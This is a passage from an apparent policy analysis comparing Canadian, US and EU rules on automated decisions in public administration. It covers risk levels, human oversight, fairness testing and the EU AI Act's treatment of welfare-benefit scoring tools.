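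The boundary between Levels II and III matters to benefit claimants. Level II covers moderate effects that are likely to be short-term and reversible. A department might assign a wrongful refusal of benefits to Level II if an appeal usually reverses it within two months, but a claimant with no savings could lose her home in that time.

Departments can require people to make all refusals even where the level does not require it. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* describes software at Canada's immigration department that can find an applicant eligible for a work permit. An officer then checks whether the person is still admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. If the software does not find an applicant eligible, the application goes to an officer, who may still approve it. This arrangement resembles California's rule for health insurers.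 Some groups can still face more scrutiny than others, because the software clears only some applicants.

### From answers to duties in one assessment

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model for the country's unemployment insurance programme. Officers must recalculate a claim when new information arrives, such as an employment record. These recalculations had created about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained the model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department would close the files where the model predicted no change, so officers could concentrate on the others.

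Some of the department's answers, under an older version of the questionnaire, were:

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Are the clients particularly vulnerable? | No | 0 |
| Are the stakes very high? | No | 0 |
| What effect will decisions have on people's economic interests? | Little or none | 1 |
| Does the system use personal information? | Yes | 4 |
| Does it combine data from several sources? | Yes | 4 |
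| Does it connect to other IT systems? | Yes | 4 |

The model scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data. The department had to publish a general explanation of the system, but it did not need peer review, notice to claimants, staff training or special approval. Software could make the decisions without a person. Some duties apply at every level, such as having a process to test for bias and telling people how to challenge a decision.

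The answer about economic interests is doubtful. To support it, the department reported that the model is 90 percent accurate at identifying claims where the benefit would not change. This could mean that 90 percent of the files the model labelled "no change" needed none, in which case closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit on record. It could also mean that the model recognised 90 percent of the files that needed no change, which would not show how many files that did need a change it wrongly closed. The department acknowledged that the worst case was closing the file of someone owed a higher benefit.

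The department did add safeguards of its own. Staff would check a random sample of the files marked "no change", and an officer would recalculate any claim if the person asked about it. The sample could reveal a high error rate, but recalculation on request helps only people who suspect a mistake, and Level I did not require the department to tell anyone about the model. The department reported that it had not analysed how the data might affect different groups, and that the system could not produce reasons for its predictions.

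The assessment shows a weakness in the directive. Peer review begins at Level II, but the department's own answers determine whether a system reaches that level, so nobody outside the department had to check the answers that kept this one at Level I.

### Systems outside the directive

The government does not appear to have published a figure for how many systems comply. Its first register of federal AI systems drew on published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. This suggests that nobody had a complete central list to check against, though it does not prove that departments broke the rules, because the register includes AI that the directive does not cover. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, an earlier government review by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists the timing of assessments' release among the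 challenges and risks.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority. The directive also excludes national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly changed them. Departments can ask a central review board for an exception to particular requirements.

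The directive also excludes software that only automates a calculation or applies clear rules set by law. This exclusion could cover the benefit claim with the outdated register entry if the software only compared household income with a legal limit, even though deciding whether to trust the address would take judgment. The directive should apply to Robodebt's averaging because officials, not the law, chose the method. But a department that wrongly believed averaging was lawful might classify it as a simple calculation and never complete an assessment.

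### The US duty to stop

In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December 2024 to adopt these practices or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. For AI that affected rights, agencies also had to check for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce those that caused unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI to make decisions.

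The Trump administration replaced this memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new version merges the two categories into one, high-impact AI. This category covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*.

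M-25-21 keeps much of the earlier structure. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff, provide human oversight and offer appeals. They had 365 days to document compliance. An agency must have a plan to discontinue any system that does not perform at an appropriate level until it complies, and must stop using a system if it cannot properly reduce the risks. But M-25-21 drops the separate duty to compare results between demographic groups. It still refers to mitigating unlawful discrimination, though an agency could test a tool's overall accuracy without finding out which group bears most of its errors.

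The memorandum does not cover AI used as part of national security systems. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency simply for ignoring it.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". Agencies must publish their waivers and justifications, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. This lets outsiders at least see when an agency has exempted itself.

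### What agencies reported after the 2026 deadline

The deadline passed on 3 April 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply, and NASA said it had removed such uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.

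Agencies took other systems out of the rules' scope by relabelling them. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These may have been sensible corrections, but they also spared the agencies the extra work that the original labels would have required.

NASA's one high-impact use still lacked an independent review, and the Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements. FedScoop reported no formal extensions and found one waiver, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not classify as high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted updated inventories nor replied. Homeland Security officers use a facial-recognition app to identify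 people. The public therefore could not tell whether the agencies had complied for the systems that might do the most harm.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an agency to list a retired AI use in one more inventory, but the agency may omit that use from later ones.

### Which design is closer to a non-automation default

The US design is closer in structure, because an agency that cannot show its safeguards are in place is supposed to stop using the tool. M-24-10 came closest because it tied the duty to stop to discrimination. But it set no maximum gap between groups, and both memoranda let agencies judge their own evidence. Green's proposal for institutional oversight would require outside approval before use.

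Canada's design is closer to the default in its result, because a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV. This requirement is stricter than the default in that it still applies even after a department proves its system fair. But the design follows the narrow reading, so a department may give officials a score that has not been proven fair as long as they make the decision. At Levels I and II, a department may automate fully without meeting any stated standard of fairness.

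Staff confirmed each flag from Amsterdam's Smart Check and made the final decision, so the model could have met Canada's human decision requirement despite the bias in its pilot. If M-24-10 had applied, the city would have had to investigate the disparity between men and women, which might have been a reason to stop. Under M-25-21, the city might have argued that the model was not a principal basis for any decision because staff checked its flags.

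US agencies have already used similar reasoning. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not need the extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Canada's guide, by contrast, lists a résumé-filtering tool as an example of what its directive covers. The Canadian definition is harder to avoid because a system only has to assist a decision to be covered.

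Waivers could weaken the US rule further. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, the National Law Review reports. Homeland Security's October 2026 policy is far looser. Its chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including a ban on a particular use, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Because one official inside the agency can lift them, the policy's bans offer little assurance to the people they are meant to protect.

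Both designs also need enough staff. Officials must decide every case at Canada's upper levels, and a US agency that switches off a tool needs people to take over its work. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency short of staff has a strong reason to rate its systems as low-risk or grant itself a waiver.

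## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

A US agency can sometimes keep a tool out of the high-impact category by arguing that its staff make the final decision. This argument is weaker under the EU AI Act, which classifies systems mainly by purpose. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties for public decisions do not apply until December 2027 or later. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most regulators have issued.

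The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency about some others and leaves the rest unregulated. Most tools that score or sort benefit claimants are high-risk, so they must meet several requirements, including human oversight.

### How the Act classifies a benefit score

Suppose a municipality buys a statistical model that scores each welfare application by how likely it is to contain an error. Caseworkers investigate applications with high scores before paying the applicants. Under the Act, the company that built the model is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. A woman's application gets a high score because the register still lists a former partner as living with her and her form does not.

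Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, apply this to a range of tools:

| Tool | Commission's draft view |
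|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags possible irregularities for a case handler to investigate | High-risk |
| Assesses applications for income support and ranks them by priority | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Gives a case handler facts about the applicant, such as age | Exempt |
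| Sends each application to the right office | Outside point 5(a) |

The municipality's model belongs in the second row, and Amsterdam's Smart Check would have belonged there too. Under the third row, an authority could not avoid being classed as high-risk by making people wait instead of refusing them.

The exemption in the fifth row comes from Article 6(3), often called the filter. A provider may exempt a listed system if it only does one of the following:

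- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The provider decides for itself whether the filter applies, but must document its reasons and register the system. The provider can never exempt a system that profiles people. The municipality's model profiles people, so it stays high-risk.

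The European Commission also writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system whose purpose is on the list. Human involvement can help show that a tool's task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to approve the result. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved.

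The filter could still exempt a chatbot that told a caseworker two adults live at the woman's address, because it would be repeating information from the register. That record is out of date, and she would be refused because of it. The Commission relies on the caseworker to review the information, but that review fails when staff trust a database too readily.

Some harmful software falls outside the Act because it does not meet the Act's definition of AI. The definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the European Commission confirms that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. One of the Act's recitals excludes software that only executes rules written by people, which would almost certainly have excluded Robodebt's income averaging. A more elaborate rule engine, such as Avola, is harder to classify because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744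 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, includes expert and knowledge-based systems in a list of AI technologies.

The guidelines still appear to be a draft. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach.

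### What the provider has to show

Under Article 9, the provider must manage the model's risks throughout its life. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the model against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

Those thresholds could serve as a stated standard of fairness, but the provider chooses them. Suppose the model wrongly flags 6 percent of correct applications from citizens and 10 percent of those from migrants. It would pass a test that allows a gap of up to five percentage points, but fail one that allows no group to be more than 25 percent more likely than another to be wrongly flagged, because migrants are 67 percent more likely. The Act does not specify which of these tests the provider should use.

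Article 10 also requires the provider to examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These duties are sensible, but Amsterdam could not have learned from them how far biased investigators had shaped its training data.

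*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) examines how these rules combine discrimination law with the fairness measures computer scientists use. It finds that most of the Act's non-discrimination rules apply only to high-risk systems. For those systems, the rules cover both input data and outputs, but they are often inconsistent, and it is unclear whether a provider can comply with all of them in practice. The paper recommends more specific methods for auditing and testing.

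The provider must tell the municipality how accurate the model is and, "when appropriate", how it performs for particular groups. The municipality should insist on these figures, because it may otherwise have no evidence about fairness until it has results from its own claimants. No outside body has to check the provider's work before the sale. Among the uses in Annex III, the European Union currently provides for independent assessment bodies only for biometric systems.

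### What Article 14 requires of an overseer

The text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the model so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the model can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
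- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the model at all; and
- stop the model safely.

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to do these things, but not that she judge each claim. A municipality could let the model refuse claims by itself while one employee with the power to intervene watched the results. If the model processed 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day, she would have about 14 seconds for each. A regulator might object that this was not effective oversight, since the measures have to match the risk. The municipality could then add staff or improve the alerts without returning every decision to a caseworker. The AI Act's oversight rule would not prevent this arrangement, although Article 22 of the GDPR might.

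In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly. The provider has a duty to enable awareness of the bias, but much of the bias comes from the context in which people use a system, which the deployer controls. A provider can print a warning in its manual, but it cannot give caseworkers more time or stop managers from questioning every override.

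Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that a duty to be aware of automation bias would be easy to enforce. If a caseworker follows a wrong score, a regulator cannot tell whether she forgot about the bias or remembered it and still found the score convincing. They suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives reason to doubt that warnings are enough.

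Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. It does not mention selective adherence or the tendency to disregard scores, which judges in Kentucky and Virginia showed. Training that covered only automation bias might encourage more overrides without making them fairer.

The case for Article 14 is stronger when overseers have information that the model lacks, as staff did in the Colorado child-protection trial. An overseer may also notice a fault that nobody thought to test for, and could do nothing about it without the power to stop the system. These are good reasons to require oversight of a system that has already passed a fairness test, but weaker reasons to let oversight replace the test.

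### The municipality's duties and the claimant's explanation

Article 26 requires the municipality, as deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The municipality must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the model and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty to inform helps the woman more than the GDPR or the UK rules do, because it applies even if a caseworker carefully reconsiders her claim.

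The Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case. A municipality could appoint well-trained overseers and then give them too much to do, although a regulator might argue that the municipality had failed to support them.

Before first using the model, a public authority must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment describes how and how often the authority will use the model, which groups it may affect, the specific risks to them, how human oversight will work, and what the authority will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The authority then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The European Union now lets the authority reuse parts of its data protection assessment and has asked its AI Office to provide a questionnaire, possibly as an automated tool.

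This resembles the written justification in Green's institutional oversight, except that no one has to approve it. The municipality has to notify the regulator but does not have to wait for an answer, so it could describe a serious risk accurately and start using the model the next day. It also does not have to prove that its overseers improve decisions.

If the municipality refuses the woman's claim on the basis of the model's output, Article 86 entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation of how the model was used in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a caseworker made the final decision, as long as the refusal significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

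Her right to an explanation is less certain if the municipality only investigates her and eventually pays. She may have waited weeks for money and had an official search her home, but the municipality could argue that Article 86 does not cover the choice of whom to investigate. An explanation of her own case also would not reveal that the model wrongly flags migrants more often than citizens.

### Where the Act restricts automation itself

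A few provisions ban AI practices rather than require human oversight of them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. One is using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. This ban applies even if an official makes the final decision, because it concerns what the prediction is based on. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

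Because the ban covers only tools that rely "solely" on profiling, a developer could add one fact that is not part of a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. Annex III lists as high-risk those tools that predict offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling, so some scores with the same purpose as COMPAS may remain lawful in Europe. A court would have to decide how much a person's criminal record changes the basis of such a score.

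For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1 percent. The figure could stay near 10 percent if the same similar-looking faces fool them both, so it matters that the second reviewer does not know the first one's answer.

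EU or national lawmakers can waive the second reviewer for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. In these fields, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception removes the safeguard where people may need it most.

Under recital 61, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This is the narrow reading of a non-automation default, with no exception for systems proven fair. The recital still allows a judge to see a score that nobody has shown to be fair, as the court did in *Loomis*. A recital also cannot create a binding duty by itself, and no article reserves judgments for people in the same words.

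### Whether unproven fairness means non-use

The Act can be read as implying a non-automation default. A provider may not sell a high-risk system until it has met the requirements, including an acceptable residual risk. A provider that cannot tell whether its model discriminates arguably cannot judge that risk acceptable, so it should not sell the model. After the sale, Article 26 requires a municipality to inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use if it has reason to think that the model presents a risk to fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. Caseworkers would then have to take over the decisions.

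The regulators' powers give this reading some support. Regulators can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and can act against a system that meets every requirement but still threatens fundamental rights. Equality bodies can also obtain documents kept under the Act, through the market surveillance authority, when they need them for their work.

But the reading depends on a standard that the Act does not supply. The Act sets no maximum difference in error rates and does not name a measure or the groups to compare. Its definition of risk comes from product safety law, where the test is whether harm goes beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable", which leaves open how much difference is acceptable. A provider that found no bias in a small group might treat that result as acceptable, even if it had too few cases to detect any. The deployer's duty is even weaker here, because without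 the data the deployer may have no reason to suspect a problem.

Article 14 also makes non-use less likely. It describes human oversight as a way to reduce risks, particularly those that "persist despite the application of other requirements". As Green warned, a provider that doubts its system's fairness can therefore point to the overseer as the remedy.

If the Act's duties had applied to Amsterdam's pilot, the city would have been both provider and deployer, because it developed and used Smart Check. The gap in wrongful flags between men and women would have been a good reason to consider suspending the model. But the city could have argued that the gap might be due to chance and that an employee checked each flag, then judged the remaining risk acceptable and continued. Under a non-automation default with a stated limit, the inconclusive result would have been enough to stop the pilot.

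Technical standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. According to an October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management. Even a good fairness standard would come from standards organisations, not from a legislature or another accountable public body.

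### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the standards and national regulators were not ready. The new date applies to the classification rules, the requirements for providers and the duties of deployers, including human oversight and the fundamental rights assessment.

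Older systems get longer. The European Union generally exempts a model first sold or used before December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For public authorities there is a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also highlights. The municipality's position would depend on the model's history:

| The benefit model | When the high-risk duties apply |
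|---|---|
| First sold or used on or after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| First sold or used earlier, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| First sold or used earlier, with no such change | By 2 August 2030 |

The compliance date depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market, not on when the municipality bought its own. A company could sell a model to one town in November 2027 and the same design to others in 2029, and none of them would have to comply until August 2030. The extra time may help agencies that would otherwise have to replace a useful system in a hurry. It also gives a provider a reason not to improve an old model, since a significant redesign would make the duties apply sooner.

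It is unclear how the delay affects the right to an explanation in Article 86. That right is in a different chapter, whose starting date remained 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the right already exists, and an agency could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk.

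The amendment also makes testing for bias easier. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use data that the GDPR specially protects, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers, and to other AI systems, when the testing is strictly necessary and other data would not be good enough. The municipality could therefore check whether its caseworkers and the model together treat disabled claimants differently, which the provider cannot find out on its own.

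The article expressly does not require deployers to run these tests. It also prohibits sharing the protected data with other parties, so a journalist or independent researcher could not simply obtain the records and repeat the analysis. Reporters met the same obstacle in Amsterdam. Outsiders could question the results only if the municipality published them in enough detail.

Organisations that use AI also no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, but they must take measures to support it. The stricter rule that overseers of high-risk systems need proper training remains, but it will not apply until the other high-risk duties do.

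### Room for a national non-automation rule

A member state that wanted to require proof of fairness would have to make its rule compatible with the Act. According to the first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI unless it explicitly authorises the restriction. Governments adopted the Act partly to stop national rules from dividing the market. A company whose welfare benefit model met every requirement could therefore challenge a national law that barred welfare offices from using the model.

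The Act explicitly permits stricter national laws on some subjects, including remote biometric identification and the protection of workers. It has no equivalent provision for laws protecting benefit claimants. The European Commission accepts in its draft that other national laws may restrict the use of an AI system, but it does not explain how far such restrictions can go before they conflict with the Act.

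A rule limited to fully automated decisions would be the easiest to defend. Public authorities already need a law to authorise most such decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a parliament could add a fairness standard to that law. For example, the law might require caseworkers to make any decision to refuse benefits until the authority had published the software's error rates for named groups and shown that the gaps between them were below a fixed limit.

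Keeping an unproven score away from caseworkers, as the broad reading requires, would be harder to defend in court because it restricts decision support that the Act allows. A government might strengthen its case by making the rule part of administrative procedure and applying it to any method of scoring people, including a paper checklist. It could also instruct its own agencies not to buy or use a model without specified evidence, which looks more like a customer's choice than a restriction on the market. A court might still object if either approach in practice excluded systems that comply with the Act. The CJEU does not appear to have ruled on this question.

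The two sets of rules could share much of their evidence. A national review could reasonably start from the provider's test results and the authority's fundamental rights assessment, as long as the law also specified the measure and required outside approval. The comparison with caseworkers would need a separate provision, because Article 4a lets organisations use protected data to look for bias in connection with AI. A welfare office with no AI could not rely on it to test whether its own staff treat ethnic groups differently, so a parliament that returned decisions to caseworkers would have to give the office another legal basis.
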